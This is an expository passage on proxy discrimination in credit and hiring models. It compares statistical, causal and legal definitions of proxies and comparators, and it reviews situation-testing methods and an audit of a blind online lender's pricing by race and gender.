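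| neighbourhood, in redlining | race | yes | yes, if race affects where people live | depends on the labels |
| pregnancy, in hiring | sex | yes | yes | no |
| Huntington's support group, in insurance | genetic information | yes | usually | yes |
| vocabulary in a job application | religion | yes | no | no |

Redlining is Prince and Schwarcz's standard example of intentional proxy discrimination, because lenders chose neighbourhoods to exclude Black customers. But a model trained on such lenders' decisions can pass the statistical test. In the earlier variation where officers refused all low-income applicants in South, comparing coefficients would not identify district as a proxy, even though the officers used it because of group, so an auditor has to know how the lender obtained the labels.

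A pregnant applicant is almost certainly a woman, but the correlation between pregnancy and sex can be low because most women aren't pregnant at any given time. If half of all applicants are women and 4% of the women are pregnant, the correlation is only about 0.14. A model that predicts absence from work would probably still use pregnancy if it were given each applicant's sex, because pregnancy helps predict which women will be absent. Pregnancy therefore doesn't count as a proxy under the statistical version of Prince and Schwarcz's definition, although most people would regard refusing to hire pregnant women as sex discrimination.

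Membership of a Huntington's support group predicts illness because members are more likely to carry the gene. Once an insurer knows who carries it, membership adds nothing to the prediction. Some people join because they carry the gene, but others join because a parent is ill. The parent's illness then explains both their membership and their 50% chance of having inherited the gene. An insurer that used membership would overcharge relatives who join but don't carry the gene.

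In their vocabulary example, Weerts and colleagues assume that education makes people less religious and also changes the words they use. A hiring model that favors an educated vocabulary would then disadvantage religious applicants. Because education affects both religiosity and vocabulary, vocabulary is a proxy for religion only under the correlation account. The applicants might still have a claim for indirect discrimination.

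Correlation is a reasonable way to start searching for proxies, since it requires no assumptions about causes, but it flags far too many features to be a basis for blame. Prince and Schwarcz's account fits the loan example best because it identifies the effect that moved from group to district when the lender deleted group. Its treatment of pregnancy and biased labels suggests that it can't be the only test.

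Tschantz treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree rather than choosing between the definitions. On this view, any precise ban would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds that American courts, scholars, states and companies also use many definitions, which leaves developers to decide "what gives a variable its racial quality".

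### A threshold for the most revealing values

Lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, partly by judgement, and regulators have given them no precise cut-off. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a cut-off. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

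Sharma's argument starts with a weakness of averages, which can hide how much particular values reveal. Weerts and colleagues used mutual information to measure the link between sex and family relationship in the Adult census data. They found a value of only 0.271, on a scale where 0 means the variables are unrelated and 1 means they are interchangeable. Yet all but one of the 19,716 husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women. The average is low because other values, such as "not in family", reveal very little about sex.

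The new test looks only at a feature's most revealing values. Let *Z* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A region *R* is a category or a range of values of the feature *X*. The test flags *X* as a proxy if

max P(*Z* = 1 | *X* in *R*) ≥ *T*

where the maximum is over all regions. In other words, at least one region must have a share of group members of *T* or more.

Setting *T* at 95% for every group would make proxies for small groups much harder to detect. The reason is Bayes' rule, here in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

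odds of membership within the region = *B* × odds of membership overall

The Bayes factor, *B*, measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more common the region's values are among group members than among everyone else. A 95% share means odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19. For a group that makes up half the population, the overall odds are 1, so *B* must be 19. For a group that makes up 3%, the overall odds are 0.03/0.97, so *B* must be 19 × 0.97/0.03, or about 614.

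Sharma instead chooses one value of *B* for all groups. If π is the group's share of the population, solving for the threshold gives

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

| Group's share of the population | *B* needed to reach a fixed 95% | *T* when *B* is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but was heavily concentrated in a tenth of a feature's values. The feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02, but the group's highest share in any region the test measured was 91%. In the Adult data, with *B* at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men, "wife" for women, and several countries of birth for racial groups, such as Jamaica and Haiti for Black people. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above birth in China as a sign of Asian or Pacific Islander race, although only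 1% of the American-born people belonged to that group.

For very small groups, the threshold may be too low. The census category "other race" covers less than 1% of the people in the data, so *T* is 13.7%. The test flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for this group, even though about 80% of the people born there were not in it. Being born there is strong evidence of membership in relative terms, but a model that penalised it would mostly affect people outside the group.

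The test can also pass features that do a lot of harm. In the loan file, 80% of Greens and 20% of Purples live in North, so *B* is 4 and Greens make up 80% of North's residents. If the limit on *B* is 19, the threshold is 95% and district passes, although it produces a 30-point gap in approvals. Sharma lets the lender choose the limit and suggests accepted features such as credit scores as reference points. These reference points probably favour existing practice, since credit scores differ between demographic groups.

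Sharma acknowledges that the test examines one feature at a time. Each of the 25 weak features in the earlier example has a *B* of only 1.5 and would pass easily, but together they reveal a person's group 85% of the time.

Lenders also seldom know their applicants' race and often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to a group is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. In a region where members make up 95% of the population, they then appear to make up 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This adjustment assumes that the errors in the estimate don't depend on the feature, so it fails when a lender tests whether postcode is a proxy using an estimate already based on the address.

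### Proxies in a single decision

Most of these methods describe a feature across a whole population. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for proxies in the explanation of one person's result. Each explanation is a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees the decision, whatever their other features are. For a high-income applicant to the blind loan model, the explanation is "high income".

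Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model based on the German Credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, savings, marital status, the purpose of the loan and the length of his last one. It doesn't mention gender, but the data contain no single women who wanted credit for a car, so everyone who matches the explanation is a man. They call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination when it omits the protected attribute but all the real people it covers have the same value of that attribute.

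They also prove that when a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though one uses the protected attribute and the other doesn't. Suppose all Greens lived in North and all Purples in South. The aware loan model and the blind one would then make the same decision about every actual applicant. The pair test would find discrimination only in the aware model, because the test also covers applicants who don't exist.

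The method recognises only perfect proxies, which is a serious limitation. In the loan file, 50 low-income Purples live in North and get loans for the same reason as 200 low-income Greens, so "low income and North" doesn't count as a factor of proxy discrimination. A rule learned from 1,000 records can also be accidental. Single women do borrow money to buy cars, so Yahya's case may reflect the dataset more than the lender. Only men match his explanation, but that doesn't prove that women get worse ratings, since the model may approve women for other reasons.

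### European law on proxies

In European Union law, using a proxy can be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. In the leading case, *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination. The classification matters because an employer can seldom justify direct discrimination, whatever its aim.

Weerts and colleagues argue that a claimant has to establish both that a feature has the capacity to act as a proxy and that the system uses it as one. Capacity requires a much stronger link than correlation. In *Maruko* (2008), the court accepted marriage as linked to sexual orientation where same-sex couples could not marry. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), it rejected country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, because people born in one country can have many ethnic origins. Sharma's test flags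 several countries of birth, so its results are a poor guide to European liability.

British judges have applied a stricter version. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. Everyone the policy disadvantaged in that age range was a man, though it didn't disadvantage every man. The courts require this kind of exact correspondence.

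The Court of Justice has sometimes accepted less. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, since some religions require head coverings. Yet such a ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

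Weerts and colleagues suggest that most of the cases fit a "but for" test. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a man of 62 would have reached pension age but for his sex. They think the test requires a deterministic link, though they acknowledge that no court has said so explicitly. District in the loan example would almost certainly fail this test, because the model also refuses 50 Greens in South. The Purple applicants would then have to claim indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify its model.

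The proxy must also have a significant influence on the decision, but it needn't be the main cause. In the British case *B v A*, a woman lost her job after her relationship with her manager ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim of direct sex discrimination because the reason for the dismissal was the end of the relationship.

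Courts have not yet decided how far this reasoning extends to complex proxies in machine learning, and a statistical cut-off is unlikely to settle the question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European courts deliberately avoid strict thresholds and judge the comparison groups, the harm and the evidence case by case.

### American law on proxies

Disparate treatment in US law is narrower than European direct discrimination because it requires intent or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Prince and Schwarcz draw on the Supreme Court's decision in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) to contrast two uses of pension status. An employer had fired a worker whose pension was about to vest. The court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. The result could have been different if the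 employer had targeted workers near vesting because it assumed they were old.

Under this rule, deliberate redlining is disparate treatment, but using a model that finds the same neighbourhoods by itself usually isn't. The model's victims have to claim disparate impact instead, and even where a statute allows that, a company can defend the practice as a business necessity. Prince and Schwarcz expect companies to show this easily when the model predicts a legitimate outcome. Other scholars would require an employer to explain why its model works and to show that the features aren't just proxies for race.

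Federal policy has moved further away from disparate impact since April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so this one does not by itself end disparate impact claims under the employment and housing laws.

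In credit, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most opposing the change, and adopted the rule as proposed, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports. The agency had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect in July 2026. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, it wrote that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

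The CFPB pointed to the statute's wording and also argued that the original effects test relied solely on legislative history, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Critics answer that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted the test for 50 years. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, a former CFPB official called the change an "open invitation" to discriminate by race. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

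The rule's effect on a lender depends on the type of loan. Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans, many car loans and some small-business credit. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force.

If the blind loan model decided mortgages, the low-income Purples in South could challenge it under federal law without proving intent. For personal loans, Regulation B would now require them to show that the lender meant to discriminate. They would probably find no evidence of this, because the lender deleted the group column and the training procedure set the weight on district without anyone choosing it as a proxy.

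## What should be held fixed when two people are compared

The blind loan model refuses a low-income Purple applicant who lives in South. To find out whether it refused her because of her group, an auditor has to compare her with someone Green. Under the pair test, that person also has low income and lives in South, and the model refuses him too. But only 20% of low-income Greens live in South. If group affects where people live, then as a Green she would probably have lived in North, where the model approves low-income applicants.

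### Two kinds of comparator

In discrimination law, the complainant is the person who claims discrimination, and the comparator is the person the complainant is compared with. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing a comparator.

A ceteris paribus ("all else being equal") comparator belongs to another group but has the same non-protected attributes, or nearly the same. If *x* and *x′* are the non-protected attributes of the complainant and the comparator, and *a* and *a′* are their groups, the condition is

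*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and *a* ≠ *a′*

where *d* measures how far apart the attributes are and ε is a tolerance. When ε is zero, the two people differ only in the protected attribute, as in the strict pair test.

A mutatis mutandis ("with the necessary changes made") comparator has the attributes that the complainant would have had as a member of the other group. Write *g*(*x*, *a*) for this adjusted profile. The condition is then

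*d*(*g*(*x*, *a*), *x′*) ≤ ε and *a* ≠ *a′*

For the Purple applicant, *g* changes South to North and leaves income alone, because half of each group has high income. Her comparator is a low-income Green applicant in North, whom the blind model approves. A blind model always gives an applicant and her ceteris paribus comparator the same decision, so only the mutatis mutandis comparator can reveal a difference. The two comparators would be the same if group had no effect on any other attribute.

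Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a university that awards tenure on publications alone. It denies tenure to Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers, so comparing her with him defeats her claim of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood tends to take more research time from academics than fatherhood does. If that disadvantage amounts to six papers, her comparator is Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. Alvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that Vincent is always the better comparator, and whether the university should answer for a disadvantage it may not have caused is a separate question.

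They consider the ceteris paribus comparator adequate when the protected attribute doesn't affect what the decision-maker is judging. For example, when a musician auditions behind a screen, the committee still hears the playing, which shouldn't depend on gender. By contrast, taking the name off a résumé leaves the applicant's school and hobbies, which may reflect race or gender as well as ability.

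### Similar people under a distance

Both conditions rely on a measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues also rely on one, since they require that a model's outputs for two people differ by at most the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between them. For a yes-or-no decision, the outputs can be each person's chance of approval.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that the strict pair test is the special case in which the distance *d* is 0 between two people who differ only in a protected attribute and 1 between any other two. The model must then treat two people identically if they are at distance 0, and can treat any other two as differently as it likes. If *d* instead compares only incomes, the Purple applicant in South is at distance 0 from a low-income Green applicant in North. The blind model fails this test because it gives them approval chances of 0 and 1.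 The result depends entirely on whether district counts as a relevant difference.

Thresholds cause a further problem. According to Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, when features vary continuously and without gaps, a yes-or-no rule satisfies the condition only if it treats everyone the same, because any other rule approves someone and refuses a person who is almost identical.

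Dwork and colleagues avoid the sharp jump at the threshold by allowing lotteries. Suppose *d* is five times the difference between two applicants' probabilities of repayment. A lender could refuse everyone below 0.60, approve everyone above 0.80 and raise the chance of approval steadily in between. Applicants at 0.69 and 0.72 would then have chances of 45% and 60%. Most borrowers would probably dislike having a lottery decide their loan.

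Ben-David and colleagues also object that a violation of the condition shows only that a model treated two people too differently, not which of them it wronged.

The hardest part is choosing the measure *d*. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this, and want the measure to be public, open to debate and typically set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They note that lenders already use a similar measure, the credit score. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking experts to rate a small sample of pairs, which is less work than rating them all but can't guarantee fairness for every pair.

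Fleisher (2021) replies in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that experts can share biases, so a larger panel won't average them out. He also points out that a college could satisfy the condition by rejecting everyone.

Fleisher's more fundamental objection is that nobody can choose *d* without already having a view of what is fair. He describes two admissions models, both trained on past decisions. One learns to prefer white applicants, and predicts success accurately because the university and the job market are racist. The other learns from a university that adds points to Black applicants' test scores, because the test is biased and they have less access to preparation. He considers the first model unfair and the second at least fairer. A distance that rules out the first model and allows the second has to include that judgement from the start.

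Dwork and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest adjusting the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. This has much the same effect as a mutatis mutandis comparator. The adjustment also supports Fleisher's point, because someone has to decide that it is fair. His objection seems to succeed against the condition as a definition of fairness, but a regulator could still use the condition to enforce a judgement made elsewhere. Fleisher wants to keep it as one method among several.

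Some choices between people may not be representable as distances. Fleisher imagines a committee that can't decide between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee still can't decide. If *d* measures distance from an ideal student, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was both before and after the retake. This is impossible because the higher score moves Claire closer to the ideal. The problem probably matters less in lending, where repayment provides a common scale.

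### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, replace the distance with a causal model. The model has an equation for each observed attribute, and background variables *U* that stand for everything about a person that the observed attributes don't cause. An auditor works out what someone would have been like in another group in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the person's *U* from their actual attributes.
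2. Action: set the protected attribute *A* to its new value.
3. Prediction: recalculate every attribute that depends on *A*, keeping *U* the same.

A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if

P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other value *a′*. Both sides describe the same person, with actual attributes *x* and *a*. The arrow means that the auditor sets *A* to a value and lets its effects follow.

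Some descriptions of this definition leave out the protected attribute's effects on other attributes. Wang and colleagues, for example, explain it as getting the same loan decision with a different race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant", which is the pair test. The original definition, by Kusner and colleagues, holds constant only what doesn't depend causally on the protected attribute.

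A model is always counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. If group affects district but not income, the lender could meet the definition by approving everyone with high income and nobody else. This rule would match 75% of the officers' decisions, compared with 90% for the blind model.

The definition can also disagree completely with the pair test. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, let a driver's taste for red be *X* = 2*A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and *U* is aggressiveness. Let the expected cost of claims be 100*U* dollars above or below a base amount. Since *U* = *X* − 2*A*, an aware regression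 finds

cost = 100*X* − 200*A*

This premium equals 100*U*, so it is counterfactually fair. But it fails the pair test, because two drivers of different races with the same taste for red pay premiums that differ by $200.

A blind regression passes the pair test but can't separate the two reasons for liking red. If half of all drivers belong to the race and *U* has a variance of 1 in each group, the coefficient on *X* falls from 100 to 50. Deleting race therefore makes members of the race pay $100 more on average than other drivers, although they cost the insurer no more and the aware model had no such disparity.

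Kusner and colleagues also tried the definition on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admissions test. They assumed that race and sex affect both scores, so they couldn't use either score directly. One of their fair models inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", that influences all the scores. Another subtracted from each score the part that race and sex predicted and used the remainder. The table gives the typical size of each model's errors.

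| Model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| both scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| both scores only (blind) | 0.894 |
| what remains of the scores after subtraction | 0.918 |
| inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Kusner and colleagues then simulated students from the "knowledge" model and changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted the blind model's predictions, though less than it shifted the predictions of the model that used race directly. Changing sex made little difference, because its estimated effect on the scores was weak. The simulation assumes that the causal model is correct, so it can't be evidence for that model.

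### What data can't settle about a causal model

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind a counterfactual are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. In the loan file, for example, suppose that group affects district and that no other factor affects both. At each income level, 80% of people would live in North if they were Green, and 20% if they were Purple. These two figures don't determine which people would live in a different district if their group were different.

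There are 200 low-income Purples in South and 50 in North. Here are three assumptions that fit the figures equally well:

| Assumption | Purples in South who would live in North as Greens | Purples in North who would live in South as Greens |
|---|---|---|
| being Green never moves anyone to South | 150 | 0 |
| a person's district as a Green is unrelated to their district as a Purple | 160 | 10 |
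| everyone would live in the other district | 200 | 50 |

The net movement to North is 150 people in every row. Even randomly assigning people to groups would not reveal which row is correct, because nobody can observe the same person as both Green and Purple.

For the applicant in South, the choice matters little. Her chance of living in North as a Green, and so of getting the loan, is between 75% and 100%. For a low-income Purple in North, who gets a loan from the blind model, the chance of losing it as a Green could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the blind model isn't counterfactually fair, while knowing very little about how some individuals would have fared in the other group.

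Kusner and colleagues respond that such models are provisional, and that developers can require approximate fairness under several competing models at once. The income-only rule would pass under all three assumptions in the table, but all three also assume that group doesn't affect income. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the definition has no meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

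### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a legal tool in which testers with matching backgrounds, but from different groups, applied for the same thing. Researchers later adapted it to search records of past decisions. For each complainant, the program finds the *k* most similar people in the complainant's own group, called the control group, and the *k* most similar people in the other group, called the test group. It then calculates

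Δ*p* = *p*c − *p*t

where *p*c and *p*t are the refusal rates in the control and test groups. A positive difference suggests discrimination.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses a causal model to generate the complainant's counterfactual and builds the test group from the people most similar to it, leaving the control group unchanged. The comparison changes from one with all else equal (ceteris paribus) to one that also adjusts the attributes affected by the protected attribute (mutatis mutandis).

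With *k* = 50, both versions of the test start from 50 low-income Purples in South, all of whom the blind loan model refused. The ordinary version compares them with the 50 low-income Greens in South, whom the model also refused, so Δ*p* is 0. If the counterfactual applicant lives in North, the new version compares them with 50 low-income Greens there, all of whom the model approved, so Δ*p* is 1.

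Using groups instead of one comparator lets the auditor check whether a difference could be due to chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri call a case statistically significant at the 5% level if

Δ*p* − 1.645 × √((*p*c(1 − *p*c) + *p*t(1 − *p*t)) / *k*) > 0

This formula works poorly in extreme cases. If the model refuses everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even with only 15 people in each group.

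They tried both versions on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, including 1,712 women. The bank's model didn't use gender and approved applicants whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew the true causal model, in which being a woman lowered an applicant's salary and balance. They also used the law-school data, with an invented rule that admitted about 2% of applicants based on grades and test scores. The table shows the number of cases found with *k* = 15 and their share of the disadvantaged group.

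| Data | Protected attribute | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated loans | gender | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) |
| law school | race | 33 (0.9%) | 256 (7.3%) |
| law school | gender | 77 (0.8%) | 78 (0.8%) |
| law school | race and gender combined | 14 (0.8%) | 130 (7.1%) |

The 288 cases included all 55 loan cases from the ordinary test. For the women whom only the counterfactual version identified, the model refused on average 92% of the control group and 99% of men with similar finances. It refused only 5% of men whose finances resembled those of the women's counterfactuals. Nearly all of the 288 cases were statistically significant.

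The law-school results fit the earlier finding that sex has little effect on the scores. If changing sex barely changes someone's other attributes, both versions use nearly the same test group. Race has a larger estimated effect, so the choice of comparator matters far more.

The last row concerns non-white women. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested race and gender separately, the counterfactual version found only eight non-white women with a positive difference on both. When they treated the combination as a single attribute, it found 130. Race had the stronger effect in these data, so the gender test usually found no positive difference and the claim of discrimination on both grounds failed. This matters in Europe because, they explain, EU law recognises discrimination on each of several grounds but not discrimination specific to their combination.

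Using an adjusted comparator doesn't always lead to a finding of discrimination. In one example, a woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048, and her male counterfactual has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. Under the bank's rule he scores about $120,000, far below the threshold, so the model would reject both.

The method can also report discrimination when the decision about a person is counterfactually fair. Alvarez and Ruggieri ran it again on the loan data with each woman and her counterfactual included in the groups. It found 420 cases. In 376 of them, the model refused the woman and would have approved her counterfactual. In the other 44, the model made the same decision for both, but its decisions differed between their groups of neighbours. In one of these cases, it refused half of the control group and nobody in the test group. On average, the finances of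 the 44 control groups were just good enough for approval, so many of these women probably got their loans. For these 44 women, the method seems to show only that the model treats people like them badly, not that it discriminated against them.

Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that testing a setting already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. The large number of loan cases partly reflects the disadvantage they built into the simulation. They present each case only as initial evidence, which a bank could rebut by showing that it needs to use salary and balance.

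### Matching real people and resetting proxies

Newer methods try to avoid causal models. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome. They compare the two only on financial features, such as income, credit score and length of employment, and exclude likely proxies such as postcode. The program can reject a match that is too dissimilar. Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that the matched person shows what the applicant would have been like in the other group.

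In the loan file, income is the only financial feature. The Purple applicant in South is equally close to all 250 low-income Greens, and the blind model approves the 200 of them who live in North. But the officers approved every Green, so no Green has the same recorded outcome as a refused Purple, and the method leaves all 250 refused Purples unmatched. Requiring matched people to have the same recorded outcome makes sense if the labels measure creditworthiness, but when the labels are biased, it can exclude the people the bias harmed. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that labels may not capture creditworthiness, partly because lenders see repayment only for the applicants they approve.

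Popoola and Sheppard use the matches to compare the model's reasons as well as its decisions. Their explanations measure how much each feature contributed relative to a reference point, and they use the same reference point for both people. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000, in a group that averages $50,000, and the match earns $62,000, in a group that averages $55,000. If each income were measured from its own group's average, the contributions would be in the ratio 10 to 7, even if the model treated income identically for both people. If both incomes are measured from the first group's average, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects the actual difference in income.

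*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) instead changes the protected attributes and their close proxies together. The auditor divides a model's inputs into "merit" features and protected ones, sets the protected ones to the values of an advantaged group, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. If the auditor lists district as a proxy, the Purple applicant in South is rescored as a Green in North and gets the loan. The 50 low-income Greens in South also get the loan when their district is changed to North, which is reasonable because the model refuses them for living where most Purples live.

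On the Adult census data, the size of the change in score identified the flagged decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging by group membership. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions on the list found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected by group. These results are weaker than they look because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose decision changes after the reset, so the measure and the target come from the same calculation. The only protected features in this test were sex, race and an indicator for being 40 or over, so it gives little evidence of how well resetting postcodes would work.

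Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but didn't bring it within the usual legal limit. According to Barach, the gap stayed too large because the merit features still carry information about the protected attributes. Dividing features into merit and proxy is therefore a judgement much like choosing a distance, and the auditor has to make it without a causal model to justify it.

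### Can anyone change race alone?

Popoola and Sheppard match real people because changing someone's race while keeping the same postcode may describe a person who hardly ever exists. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An auditor who wants to know whether a program responds to race can use an impossible applicant, just as an engineer can test a bridge with a load it will never carry. An impossible comparator is much less useful for establishing what would have happened to a real person. In the loan file, 50 low-income Greens live in South, so the strict comparator is unusual but not impossible.

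The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a deeper objection in a 2019 law review article, which Alvarez and Ruggieri discuss at length. She argues that race is a social category that has shaped people's opportunities and how others interpret their other traits. A Black applicant and a white applicant with the same record did not reach it in the same way, so it is a mistake to treat them as identical except for race. She also applies this criticism to résumé experiments, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. In a 2020 paper, she and Lily Hu extend the argument to sex and to causal models in machine learning.

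Alvarez and Ruggieri accept her criticism of the ceteris paribus comparator and propose the mutatis mutandis comparator instead. They also complain that she offers no other way to test for discrimination, though courts still need evidence. Their comparator addresses only part of her objection. It allows race to change an applicant's salary or district, but it still represents race as a single variable that causes the others. If race also affects what a given salary or district means, adjusting the numbers isn't enough.

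Kusner and colleagues defend treating race as a cause by regarding "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Swapping the names on résumés is one such change, and it alters only the race that an employer perceives. This seems a good defence of the résumé experiments, which test how employers respond to the race they perceive. It helps less with the blind loan model, which receives neither a name nor a group. An auditor of that model can change only income or district, and has to decide which of them counts as part of changing the applicant's group.

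## Evidence from lending and other scoring models trained without the attribute

The blind loan model disadvantages the Purples, but real models trained without race or sex don't always hurt the group one would expect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits a large US online lender whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement or the use of race or gender. The audit's main data are 79,251 three-year loans that the lender made in 2019, including each borrower's monthly repayments and every feature the lender's model used. The lender can't legally ask borrowers for their race or gender, so it estimated gender from their names and race from their names and addresses.

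This lender would pass the pair test because two borrowers with the same features pay the same rate. For the same reason, as Coots and colleagues point out, a regression of interest rates on race that adjusted for all of the lender's features would show no disparity.

### A test based on profit

A test for bias in lending that goes back to Gary Becker compares the returns a lender earns on different groups. If a lender predicts risk accurately and has to compete for customers, it should earn about the same return on every group, because it charges riskier borrowers just enough to cover their extra defaults. If one group's loans earn more than another's, that group is paying too much for its level of risk.

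The return is the annualised internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent. A lender that lends $100 and gets $108 back a year later earns 8%. Defaults lower the return and can make it negative.

Default rates alone can't show whether a lender held two groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender judges every applicant's risk correctly and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved applicants have a risk near 2% in one group and near 8% in the other, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both. This is called the problem of inframarginality. Comparing returns on the loans largely avoids this problem because the interest rate already reflects the risk.

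| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| white, Hispanic and Asian | 10.6% to 12.4% | 19.1% to 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid on average 0.8 percentage points more interest than white borrowers, but the extra interest didn't cover the losses from their extra defaults. Women paid almost the same rate as men and defaulted less. Relative to risk, the lender's pricing therefore favoured Black borrowers and men. An auditor who looked only at interest rates might conclude instead that the lender was overcharging Black borrowers.

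Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that the lender, out of caution, wanted a higher return on riskier loans. It did set its target returns that way, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so caution should have made their loans slightly more profitable. The second was that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. A simulation in which every approved applicant took the loan they first asked for produced similar gaps.

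### Where the blind model went wrong

The lender wouldn't share its risk scores, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same features and checked its calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of default do default. The researchers' model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

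The lender's own model probably made the same errors. Its interest rates rise with its risk scores, so people paying the same rate should default equally often, regardless of group. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

A blind model averages over borrowers with the same features, so it would make these errors if Black borrowers default more often than others with those features and women default less often. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much they can rely on friends and relatives in a difficult month, which a credit file doesn't record, but they can't establish the cause. They cite earlier research that found similar patterns, with credit scores understating risk for Black borrowers and criminal risk assessments overstating women's risk of reoffending.

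When they added race and gender, the model became calibrated for every group. They estimate that if a lender used it, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and rise by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would hardly change for the other groups.

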